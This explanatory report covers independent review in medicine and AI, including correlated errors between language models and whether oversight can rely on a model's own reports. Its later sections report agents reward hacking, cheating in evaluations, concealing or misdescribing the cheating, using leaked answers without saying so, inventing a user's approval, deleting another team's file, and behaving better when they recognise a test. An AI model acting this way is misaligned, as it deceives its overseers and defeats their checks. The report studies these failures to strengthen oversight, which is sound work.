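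| Correlation (r) | Errors both miss | First reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 24.8% | 18% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 0% |

Errors can be correlated because the reviewers learned from the same material, because one saw the other's answer, or because of the case itself, as when two radiologists both miss a tumour that does not show on the image.

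A second reviewer also adds false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and two reviewers each catch 70% of the wrong answers and mistakenly flag 5% of the right ones. One reviewer alone flags 70 wrong answers and 45 right ones. If a flag from either reviewer counts and their mistakes are unrelated, the pair flags 91 wrong answers and about 88 right ones. That is 21 more errors caught and about 43 more false alarms. If the correlation is 0.5 for both kinds of mistake, both increases are half as large. A third reviewer can settle the disagreements, but this adds work.

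### Second opinions on real patients

*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) compares the diagnoses of 286 patients before and after primary care clinicians referred them to an academic medical centre. The final diagnosis matched the original in about one case in eight and refined it in two-thirds. In 62 cases, roughly a fifth, it was distinctly different.

Clinicians often refer people because they cannot work out what is wrong, so this result does not show that they are wrong a fifth of the time with ordinary patients. The specialists could also order new tests, which gave them external feedback as well as a fresh view of the case. The study could not count cases where the specialist replaced a right diagnosis with a wrong one, because it treated the final diagnosis as correct. Care in the first 30 days cost significantly more for patients whose diagnosis changed,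 perhaps because they were the hardest to diagnose.

Other studies found fewer changes. Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen (2020), in *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine*, followed 173 patients whose doctors referred them to a Utrecht clinic for a second opinion. The clinic made a new diagnosis in 13% of them and started a new treatment in 56%. *Patient-initiated second medical consultations*, a review, reports that second opinions confirmed the diagnosis in 50% to 57% of cases and changed it in 13% to 15%. In one group of lung cancer patients, the second opinion differed on the diagnosis for 9% and on the recommended treatment for 37%. Counting only changed diagnoses therefore understates how often second opinions affect care.

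Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues (2019), in *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, found 26 studies, nine of them randomised, of interventions that clinicians had tried with real patients. Some hospitals missed fewer injuries after their trauma teams began re-examining patients. In one emergency department, error rates fell significantly when physicians read X-rays immediately, a radiologist read them again within 12 hours, and staff discussed common errors at a monthly meeting. That study had no randomised control group, and its results don't separate the effect of the second reading from that of the meetings.

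### Pooling independent diagnoses

Researchers can measure the value of independence more cleanly by combining diagnoses from physicians who never saw one another's answers. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) did this with mammograms in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, testing several rules for combining radiologists' decisions, including a majority vote on whether to call the patient back. Under every rule, the combined decisions detected more cancers and produced fewer false alarms than single radiologists did. A vote can improve both because the other radiologists usually outvote an isolated mistake, whether it is a miss or a false alarm.

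Pooling diagnoses can also make them less accurate. Ralf Kurvers of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin led a study of two existing sets of diagnoses. According to *Are Five Docs Better than One for Diagnosis?* (2016), 101 radiologists had read 182 mammograms, and 40 dermatologists had assessed 108 skin lesions. The Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* reports that groups beat their best member only when the members were about equally accurate. When accuracy varied too much, following the best doctor was better.

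Independent checks can lower accuracy when the checkers are weaker than the doctor or model they are checking. Three doctors who are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, will reach the right majority decision about 90% of the time. But if one is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right only 79% of the time, because the weaker two can outvote the best. Similarly, in Reitich's experiment with arithmetic problems, the stronger model became much less accurate after it saw the weaker one's solutions.

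General diagnosis is harder than the yes-or-no judgement needed for a mammogram or skin lesion, because the answer could be any of thousands of diseases. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, using 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians and students practise diagnosis. The 2,069 participants, mostly residents or other trainees, each gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses. The researchers gave one point to a participant's first choice, half a point to the second and a third of a point to the third, then added up each diagnosis's points across a group. They counted an individual or group as correct if the right diagnosis was among the top three.

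| People whose lists were combined | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 75.0% |
| 5 | 80.3% |
| 9 | 85.6% |

Adding a second person produced more than half of the total gain. Pairs of non-specialists were right in 77.7% of cases in a given specialty, compared with 66.3% for individual specialists in that field, although this comparison covered only 166 cases.

The pairs' results also give an upper limit on how correlated the misses were. If neither person lists the right diagnosis, their combined list cannot contain it. Pairs failed in 25% of cases, so both members missed the diagnosis in at most 25%. Each person missed it 37.5% of the time, so if their misses were independent, both would have missed it in 14% of cases. By the formula, the correlation was at most about 0.47.

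Groups of nine still beat individuals by almost 20 percentage points when each person and each group had just one diagnosis, which is harder than having their top three counted. But somebody has to decide whether "hyperparathyroidism" and "parathyroid adenoma" count as the same answer. In the 2019 study, one of the researchers scored every answer by hand. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* describes such scoring as slow and open to disagreement. Nine physicians per patient would also be too expensive for routine care. Scott and Crock (2020), in *Diagnostic error*, put the gain from second opinions among peers at up to a third, but Barnett and colleagues' results support that figure only for the larger groups.

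### AI as a reader of mammograms

Independent double-checking is more routine in breast screening than in any other part of medicine. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how many programmes require two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, with disagreements settled by discussion or a further reader. Radiologists are in short supply and read hundreds of images a week, most of them normal.

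According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Germany's programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, even with two readers. Screening misses some cancers because they are hard to see or grow quickly between appointments, and adding more readers of the same kind would do little to catch them.

AI software and radiologists might miss different cancers. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, the software rated each mammogram's risk. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, all with access to the software's findings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. *Augmentation or erosion?*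 (Sánchez, 2026) brings them together with the earlier analyses.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers detected) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women called back, among the first 80,033 | 2.2% | 2.0% |

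Reading with AI support missed about a fifth of cancers instead of about a quarter, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The difference in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI support was no worse. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm, so some of the additional cancers found with AI support may not have needed treatment.

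MASAI does not show how much of the gain came from independence, because the radiologists saw the software's findings. *AI software as a third reader* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study with a cleaner design, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. An image went to a joint discussion if either radiologist or the software flagged it. Together, the three readings did better than conventional reading.

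In November 2026, England began a trial to test whether AI can replace the second reader of mammograms. The trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It includes 30 screening sites (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026).

### AI checks on clinicians' decisions

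An AI adviser stops being an independent check once the clinician starts to follow it. Sánchez's review covers a mammography experiment in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and a trial in which wrong advice misled even physicians trained to use AI. In the formula, deference raises r because the clinician repeats the AI's mistakes. Long use might also weaken the clinician's own skills. In one colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found growths called adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared two periods, so other changes could explain the drop.

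Clinicians can also ignore good advice. In a randomised trial on written cases, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that clinicians form their own view before consulting the system and then investigate any disagreement.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested a tool at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. The tool used an OpenAI model to read the patient's record as the clinician filled it in, and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians made their own decisions first and could respond to a warning or dismiss it. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians looked for errors in a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment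 errors than those without.

These are relative reductions, so most errors remained. The researchers found no clear difference in how patients fared. OpenAI also took part in the study, which tested its own model. Still, this is one of the few tests of any diagnostic check in ordinary care, and it found a benefit, unlike Ely and Graber's test of checklists of possible diagnoses in primary care.

The two judgements can also be made separately and combined only at the end. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combining answers from physicians and five language models on more than 2,100 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups made up only of physicians or only of models, which the researchers attribute to physicians and models making different kinds of error.

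### What the reviewer shares with the author

The table lists kinds of reviewer that can check a language model's answer, roughly in order of how much they share with the model that wrote it. The human expert is an exception to this order because the expert's independence depends on how the review is arranged.

| Check | What it shares with the author | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Same session | Model, conversation, evidence | Another pass |
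| Fresh session | Model and usually evidence | Distance from the earlier working |
| Different model | Much of the training material, usually evidence | Partly different knowledge |
| Tool or test | The way the author set up the problem | A result that comes from calculation or from running the code |
| Formal proof checker | The formal statement of the claim | A check of every logical step |
| Human expert | Evidence, and the author's view if the expert sees it first | Other knowledge and outside information |

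*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared a model's reviews of its own work in the same session with its reviews in a fresh one. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, including code, technical documents and scripts for talks, and each piece contained five planted errors. The model then reviewed each piece in four ways: in the session where it had written the piece, again in that session with the first review in view, in a fresh session with only the finished piece, and in a fresh session with both the piece and the original request.

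Song scored each review with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported problems that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that the review reports. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. For example, if a document has 20 errors and a review reports ten problems, five of them real, the review's precision is 50%, its recall is 25% and its F1 is 33%.

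| Review | Real errors found per piece (of 5) | False alarms per piece | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished piece only | 1.4 | 3.1 | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 1.4 | 4.2 | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 1.1 | 3.2 | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 1.1 | 4.4 | 21.7% |

A fresh session clearly beat a second review in the same session. In the paper's first version, Song also reported that a fresh session beat a single review in the same session, but withdrew that finding after checking the records. For one run of the single review, 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, so nobody could confirm that they came from the model. Without that run, chance could explain the difference. The fresh session also ranked first in only one of the three runs.

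A difference in language complicates even the comparison with the second review. The pieces were in Korean, and the model reviewed them in Korean in the original session but in English in a fresh one. The scoring program compared the reviews with Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have lowered the English reviews' scores.

Every version missed more than 70% of the planted errors and raised at least two false alarms for each error it found. At that miss rate, adding a second reviewer would still leave most errors uncaught, even if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated. If each misses 73% of errors, both will miss 53%.

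A fresh session removes the earlier conversation, and with it much of the self-attribution bias described in the previous section, but it doesn't change the model's abilities. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about medical images, then judged their own answers in a fresh session. They accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues tested whether the models were simply lenient by having each one judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. At the low end of that range, a model that accepted 60% of another model's errors would accept about 78% of its own.

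When a model solved the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it still made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. Errors recurred even without the earlier answer to influence the model, because whatever made it misread the image the first time usually did so again.

When the models used their own verdicts to revise their answers over five rounds, they corrected between 1.5% and 5.9% of their initially wrong answers, depending on the set of questions. At the end, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong, and the models accepted them.

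Asking a narrower question worked better. Jin and colleagues had the model produce a rival answer, then identify one visible feature that would decide between the two. For example, if one answer puts a shadow in the left lung and the other puts it in the right, the deciding feature is the shadow's location. The model then examined the image for that feature without seeing either answer. This test revoked 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones. Like the better checklists for physicians, it sent the reviewer back to specific evidence. But it missed most of the errors, and revoking an acceptance does not supply the right answer.

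### How similar are different models' mistakes?

Different models often make the same errors, though differences in their training should reduce the overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap using public results from two large sets of models. In one set, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the other set, with 349 models and usually ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

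A mistake shared by both models is especially harmful in a review, because the second model's agreement makes the wrong answer look confirmed. If the second model makes a different mistake, the disagreement at least shows that something is wrong.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when different companies had built them. Kim and colleagues had some models judge the others' answers by comparing them with their own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared errors as correct. They underrated models more accurate than themselves.

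Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. The measure therefore takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most there could be:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

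A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. Among 130 models, the value rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers.

Across nine AI judges of free-text answers, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's also got higher marks than their accuracy justified. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of answers from a small model in its own family as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the small model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama 51%.

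*Hidden Clones* (2026) gives correlations that fit directly into the formula, which the other two papers do not. It studied 17 models that answer questions about images. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. The following results use these figures and again assume that each reviewer misses 30% of errors.

| Second reviewer | Errors both miss | First reviewer's misses that the second catches |
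|---|---|---|
| Model from the same family | 23% | 23% |
| Model from another family | 20% | 33% |
| Reviewer with unrelated errors | 9% | 70% |

Using a reviewer from a different model family helps, but it closes only about a fifth of the gap between a reviewer from the same family and one with unrelated errors. In another calculation, *Hidden Clones* found that the 17 models together were worth fewer than three independent voters. These correlations come from models answering questions and may not hold when one model reviews another's work. A model that would get a question wrong might still notice a flaw in another's reasoning. The correlations are also averages over easy and hard questions, and they arise partly because some questions are hard for every model. The same is true of the correlation among physicians in the Human Diagnosis Project, which was at most 0.47 on a very different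 task.

Repeated checks by one model can catch only so many errors. Suppose a model always accepts a fifth of the errors and has an even chance of catching each of the others on each check. One check lets through 60% of all errors, two let through 40% and three let through 30%, but more checks can never bring the figure below 20%.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) proposes a test of whether such a ceiling matters. A developer collects errors the author model has actually made, has the reviewer judge each one twice, and measures how strongly the two verdicts correlate. If the correlation is low, repeating the same kind of check is a cheap way to catch more errors. If it is high, the developer should spend the money on another family of models, outside evidence or a tool. The errors must be the author model's own because a reviewer may respond differently to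 another model's mistakes, as Jin and colleagues found.

### Tests, proof checkers and experts

A tool can check an answer without relying on any model's judgment. Running a program shows whether it crashes, and a calculator gives the same sum whatever answer a model proposed. In Stav and colleagues' logic problems, a short program could check any proposed solution perfectly, whereas the models' own reviews left some errors uncorrected.

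But a tool checks only the question that someone gives it. In the gift bag problem from the first section, a calculator would have confirmed every multiplication, because GPT-3.5 made its mistake when it set up the problem and subtracted the absent guests twice. Software tests have the same limit. If the model that wrote the code also writes the tests, it can misunderstand the task in the same way both times, and the faulty code will pass.

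Tools also make errors of their own, and they tend to repeat them. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examines a common method of training in which a model answers the same mathematics problem several times and an automatic verifier marks each answer. With eight answers per problem, the verifier's errors had a correlation of 0.53. The number of independent samples that eight correlated ones are worth is

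8 ÷ (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7

The errors were most correlated for answers that are hard to parse, such as fractions, square roots and intervals. If the verifier cannot parse the correct form of an answer, it is likely to mark that answer wrong each time.

A formal proof checker leaves much less room for error. It accepts only proofs written in a formal language, where each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of an important class of mathematical structures. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, wrote the formal version in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, that human reviewers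 had missed.

An agent's confidence in a step could not make the checker accept it. Correlated mistakes among the agents hardly mattered, because a false step would fail however many of them agreed on it. But a checker does not establish that the formal definitions match what mathematicians mean, or that the final statement is the theorem people wanted. It also depends on its starting assumptions and software being sound. Somebody still has to read the definitions and the final statement, though that is far less work than reading 15,000 pages.

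No comparable language exists for most questions, including whether a patient has coeliac disease. For these, the most independent reviewer may be a human expert, who can examine the patient, order a test or ask what the user wanted. But an expert's time costs far more than another call to a model, which is why Song left out a human comparison. A model's critique might speed up the expert's review, but an expert who reads it first may adopt its mistakes, as the mammogram readers did.

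## How far can oversight rest on what a model says about itself?

Oversight here means people finding out whether a model's work is correct and its conduct acceptable. It can rest only partly on the model's own account. Overseers can use an admission to decide where to look, but a model's silence is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Models that have cheated on a task often fail to mention it, or describe what they did as allowed.

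### Where developers already use self-critique

In 2022 Anthropic built self-critique into training with a method called Constitutional AI. A model answered prompts, criticised each answer against a written principle and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices determined which behaviour training rewarded. People wrote the principles but no longer had to label harmful answers.

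Anthropic still trains its Claude models towards a written constitution, and it now also has models check other models' conduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, screened training episodes for cheating, and Claude Mythos 5 scored the new model's behaviour in about 4,100 simulated investigations.

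Mythos 5 also reviewed a draft of the safety assessment, with access to many of Anthropic's internal discussions. It judged the draft accurate but objected to some omissions, including two observations that staff had grouped with a reported incident. Anthropic published the review and replied that it needed outside partners' permission to describe the two observations. Readers learned from the review about gaps they could not have found themselves. But Mythos 5 is closely related to the model under assessment, so the two models may share blind spots.

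Coding agents often review their own changes, run tests and write a summary for the user. A user who doesn't read the code depends heavily on that summary, and self-attribution bias may make it too favourable. Some products include human review, such as Anthropic's Claude Security, which scans code for weaknesses and suggests patches for people to check.

Critiques can also help people judge a model's work. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. The models also seemed to have relevant knowledge that did not appear in their critiques. In 2024 OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, which caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms than it did alone.

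In *ACT as Human* (2025), one model labels data, and either that model or another critiques the labels to pick out doubtful ones for human review. Critiques by a different model worked better than self-critiques, possibly because models tend to favour their own output.

In all these cases, a person can compare the critique with the summary, code or label. If a critique points to a particular line of code, the person can check that line and doesn't have to trust the critic. A statement such as "I followed the rules throughout" is much harder to check, because the evidence may be spread over hundreds of steps.

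### Honest mistakes and rewarded conduct

Most self-correction experiments concern honest mistakes, where the model gains nothing by leaving the error in place. Reward hacking, cheating on a task to pass an automated check, is different because training may have rewarded it.

Suppose an agent has to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests. It can't find the fault, so it makes the program return the expected answers for those tests. If the grader sees only the test results and the agent's summary, the agent gets full reward when the summary omits the trick and might get none when the summary mentions it. Over many tasks, this kind of training makes the model more likely to leave such tricks out of its summaries, whether or not it has anything like an intention to deceive.

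Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded bad conduct. Some training tasks opened on a login screen but did not give the model a password, which encouraged it to guess one. When Anthropic tested its models on other tasks with a login screen, every model tried to guess the credentials in every run. An audit found that around half of the environments for training computer use encouraged cheating or allowed it. Anthropic removed them from future training until it could improve them.

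Task instructions can also make passing the check look like the goal. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes agents, built on six frontier models, that were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before seeing any teammate's work, 33% cheated.

Evidence about honest mistakes does not settle whether models will report conduct such as copying an answer from a file. A model that misses an arithmetic slip has failed to notice it, but an agent that copied its answer has the copying in its own record of the session. Whether the agent reports the copying may not depend on how good it is at arithmetic or at finding arithmetic errors.

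Mistakes and cheating also differ in how likely they are to survive training. Researchers can find a model's mistakes on a benchmark with an answer key, and developers can train against them. But when cheating earns a reward, the grader has missed it or failed to penalise it. Training has therefore done least to discourage the conduct that overseers most need to hear about.

### What models say after they have cheated

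The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by attacking a simulated system within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any action outside those limits as cheating, whether or not the model intended to deceive. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five models and all of them cheated, some by searching the internet for solutions.

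When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged an action but called it allowed, and AISI accepts that they may have misunderstood the rules.

The models often cheated without discussing it in their written reasoning, so that reasoning was not a reliable way to catch them. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns in its reasoning about prohibited actions, then carried them out anyway.

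*BAITBENCH* (2026) gives more detail about what agents write. It gave them machine-learning tasks that contained optional shortcuts. Two automated judges agreed that the agent had cheated in 681 runs, and another model then classified what the agent wrote in those runs. The last three rows below come from subtracting the published totals.

| What the agent wrote | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy | 291 | 43% |
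| Questioned whether the method was valid | 113 | 17% |
| Discussed only whether the result would hold on new data | 225 | 33% |
| Showed no awareness, or left no usable text | 52 | 8% |

The agent's reports raised doubts about its method in about one run in six. In many more runs, an overseer could have spotted the shortcut from the agent's description of what it did. The facts in a self-report can therefore be useful even when the model's assessment of them is wrong.

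A model's account of its own work can also get the facts wrong. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a few days of tentative tests on Claude Fable 5.2. An automated grader flagged some of the model's solutions as cheating, but the model's explanations were so convincing that peralice at first blamed the grader. peralice then looked more closely and found that the grader was right, because the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described and the difference mattered.

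How a model behaves in tests may also be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere. On one task, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. If such cues also make a model more likely to admit cheating, a test that is recognisable as one will overstate how often the model reports its cheating in ordinary work.

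### False reports and missing facts

Anthropic measured honest reporting in two ways and got very different results. In one, an automated classifier compared the model's final report with what it had done during training. On the same set of tasks, the classifier found contradictions in 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1, down from 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model compared. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

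The other test used coding tasks whose solutions were already in the files, for instance in a newer version of the same software. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user.

These two percentages are compatible because they come from different conditions and count different failures. Every task in the coding test offered a leaked answer, while most training episodes probably didn't. An agent that writes "I fixed the bug and the tests pass" may be telling the truth while leaving out that it copied the fix. That report would pass the classifier's comparison but mislead a user who wanted to know whether the agent could solve the problem unaided. A low rate of false statements therefore doesn't show that reports include what an overseer needs.

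A model that is honest in one setting may not be honest in another. In simulated investigations, Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than earlier models did. But it was more willing than other recent Claude models to make claims it had identified as false, such as that the moon landing was faked, when a developer's instructions called for them. In its reasoning, it noted that the claims were untrue but treated the request as low in harm.

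Monitoring of Anthropic's internal use found a more serious false report. One deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 quoted an approval the user had never written. Such attempts to get around restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, but a system that relies on the model's account of what a person authorised has no protection when that account is false.

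### Training a model to admit what it did

If admitting a fault lowers a model's reward, training will tend to suppress admissions. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this in December 2025 by training models to write a confession separate from the main answer, and by rewarding honesty in the confession separately from performance on the task.

In a simple example, a model earns one point for a cheat that passes the tests. If a single grade covers both the answer and the model's report, admitting the cheat may lose that point, so the model can score higher by denying it. If the two are graded separately, the model keeps the point whatever it confesses and earns another for an accurate confession.

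Separate rewards for the task and the confession remove the penalty for confessing, but the grader still has to judge whether the confession is accurate. A false denial that convinces the grader gets the same reward as an honest report. The confession reward also does nothing by itself to discourage cheating, because the model keeps the task reward it got by cheating. If developers used confessions to take that reward away, they would restore the incentive to hide cheating.

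In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), researchers trained models on examples in which the model sometimes made an honest factual mistake and then admitted it when asked. They later gave the models tasks with a secret second objective, told them to complete it without being caught, and questioned them about it.

When questioned, the ordinary model gave deceptive answers that revealed none of the hidden objectives. Questioning the trained models detected hidden objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where the maximum is 1. Their answers disclosed between 28% and 100% of the details.

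This is encouraging because practice at admitting simple errors carried over to admitting something the models had been instructed to hide. But the prompt had told the models exactly what the secret was. A model that picks up a habit through reward might never be given such a description, and if it regards a shortcut as normal practice, it may not recognise it as a secret. In AISI's tests, models that described their cheating as allowed might have answered a question about hidden objectives sincerely and still left overseers uninformed.

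### What hospitals learn from their own reports

Hospitals have a longer history of relying on staff to report what went wrong. Staff file an incident report when care harms a patient, and managers are supposed to use the reports to prevent a repeat. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has compared the harm hospitals recorded with the harm its own reviewers found in patients' medical records.

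In 2012, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* estimated that incident reporting captured only 14% of harm events among patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. HHS OIG's later *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* traced events from 2018. Hospitals had missed 49% of the 299 events it covered among 770 patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*.

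The drop in missed events from 86% to 49% may partly reflect better reporting. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the later investigation also counted events as captured if hospitals had detected them through other surveillance systems. The share captured by voluntary reports alone could still be well below half.

Many of the gaps came from disagreement over what counts as harm. Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that in 46% of the unrecorded events, staff did not consider the event to be patient harm. In other cases, hospitals did not normally record events of that kind. Staff who did not consider an event harmful could answer sincerely and still leave the overseer uninformed, as could the models that acknowledged an action but called it acceptable.

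However, the inspector general had judged only 43% of the harms in 2018 to be preventable, according to Becker's Hospital Review, so many unreported events involved no mistake that anyone could have admitted. Incident reports may be even worse at capturing diagnostic errors, because a physician who has missed a disease usually doesn't know there is anything to report.

Even when hospitals knew about an event, they did not always report it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* identified 15 events that hospitals had recorded internally and were required to report to outside authorities, of which they reported five. The sample is tiny and does not show whether staff misunderstood the rules or had reasons to keep quiet, but the duty to report was clearly not enough to ensure that hospitals did so.

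Reviewers could find the missing events because the medical record existed whether or not anyone filed an incident report. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is an automatic log of the commands it ran and the files it opened, and a summary written by the agent would be a poor substitute.

HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies agree on common definitions of harm. Common definitions might also improve models' self-reports. Asking a model "Did you open any file outside the project folder?" leaves less to its judgement than asking "Did you cheat?", and overseers can check the answer against a log.

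### What an admission or a silence is worth

How much an overseer can learn from a model's silence depends partly on how often the model cheats, which varies widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of 20 models on ordinary tasks that leave room for cheating. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

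In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. However, the tracker's percentages measure only how often a model cheats, not how often it admits cheating. A model that rarely cheats might still hide most of the cheating it does.

The two rates can be combined. Write c for the share of runs in which a model cheats and a for the share of those runs in which it admits cheating. If it never confesses to something it did not do, the share of its silent runs that conceal a cheat is

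c(1 − a) ÷ (1 − ca)

The table applies this to four models. Their cheating rates come from Gray Swan's test, and the figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is the one given in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The admission rates are assumptions for illustration.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Silent runs that conceal a cheat, if the model admits half | If it admits nine in ten |
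|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 10.3% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 45.8% | 14.4% |

Even if Gemini 3.8 Flash reported nine in ten of its cheats, about one in seven of the runs in which it reported no cheating would still contain a cheat. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that proportion would be far lower even if it reported a much smaller share of its cheats, mainly because it seldom cheats. Cheating rates also depend on the tasks. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on the benchmark that peralice used, more than twice its rate on Gray Swan's benchmark.

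The case for collecting self-reports is that asking one more question at the end of a task uses little computing, and reviewers can quickly check an admission that names a specific file or command. A false confession wastes a reviewer's time but does no other obvious damage. Even if a model admitted only a third of its cheating, overseers would learn about cases they might otherwise have missed, and a cluster of admissions could expose a fault in the task or the training.

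If overseers looked less closely whenever a model reported no problems, they would check least where the model had left something out. They could also dismiss a correct warning because of a plausible explanation, as nearly happened with Fable 5.2. Self-reports can add to logs, tests and outside review with little extra effort, but using them to justify cutting back on those checks is dangerous.

Developers also need to control who sees an admission, because agents that read it in a shared log might learn to cheat the same way. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected it. It would therefore be safer to send admissions only to the people or systems responsible for oversight.
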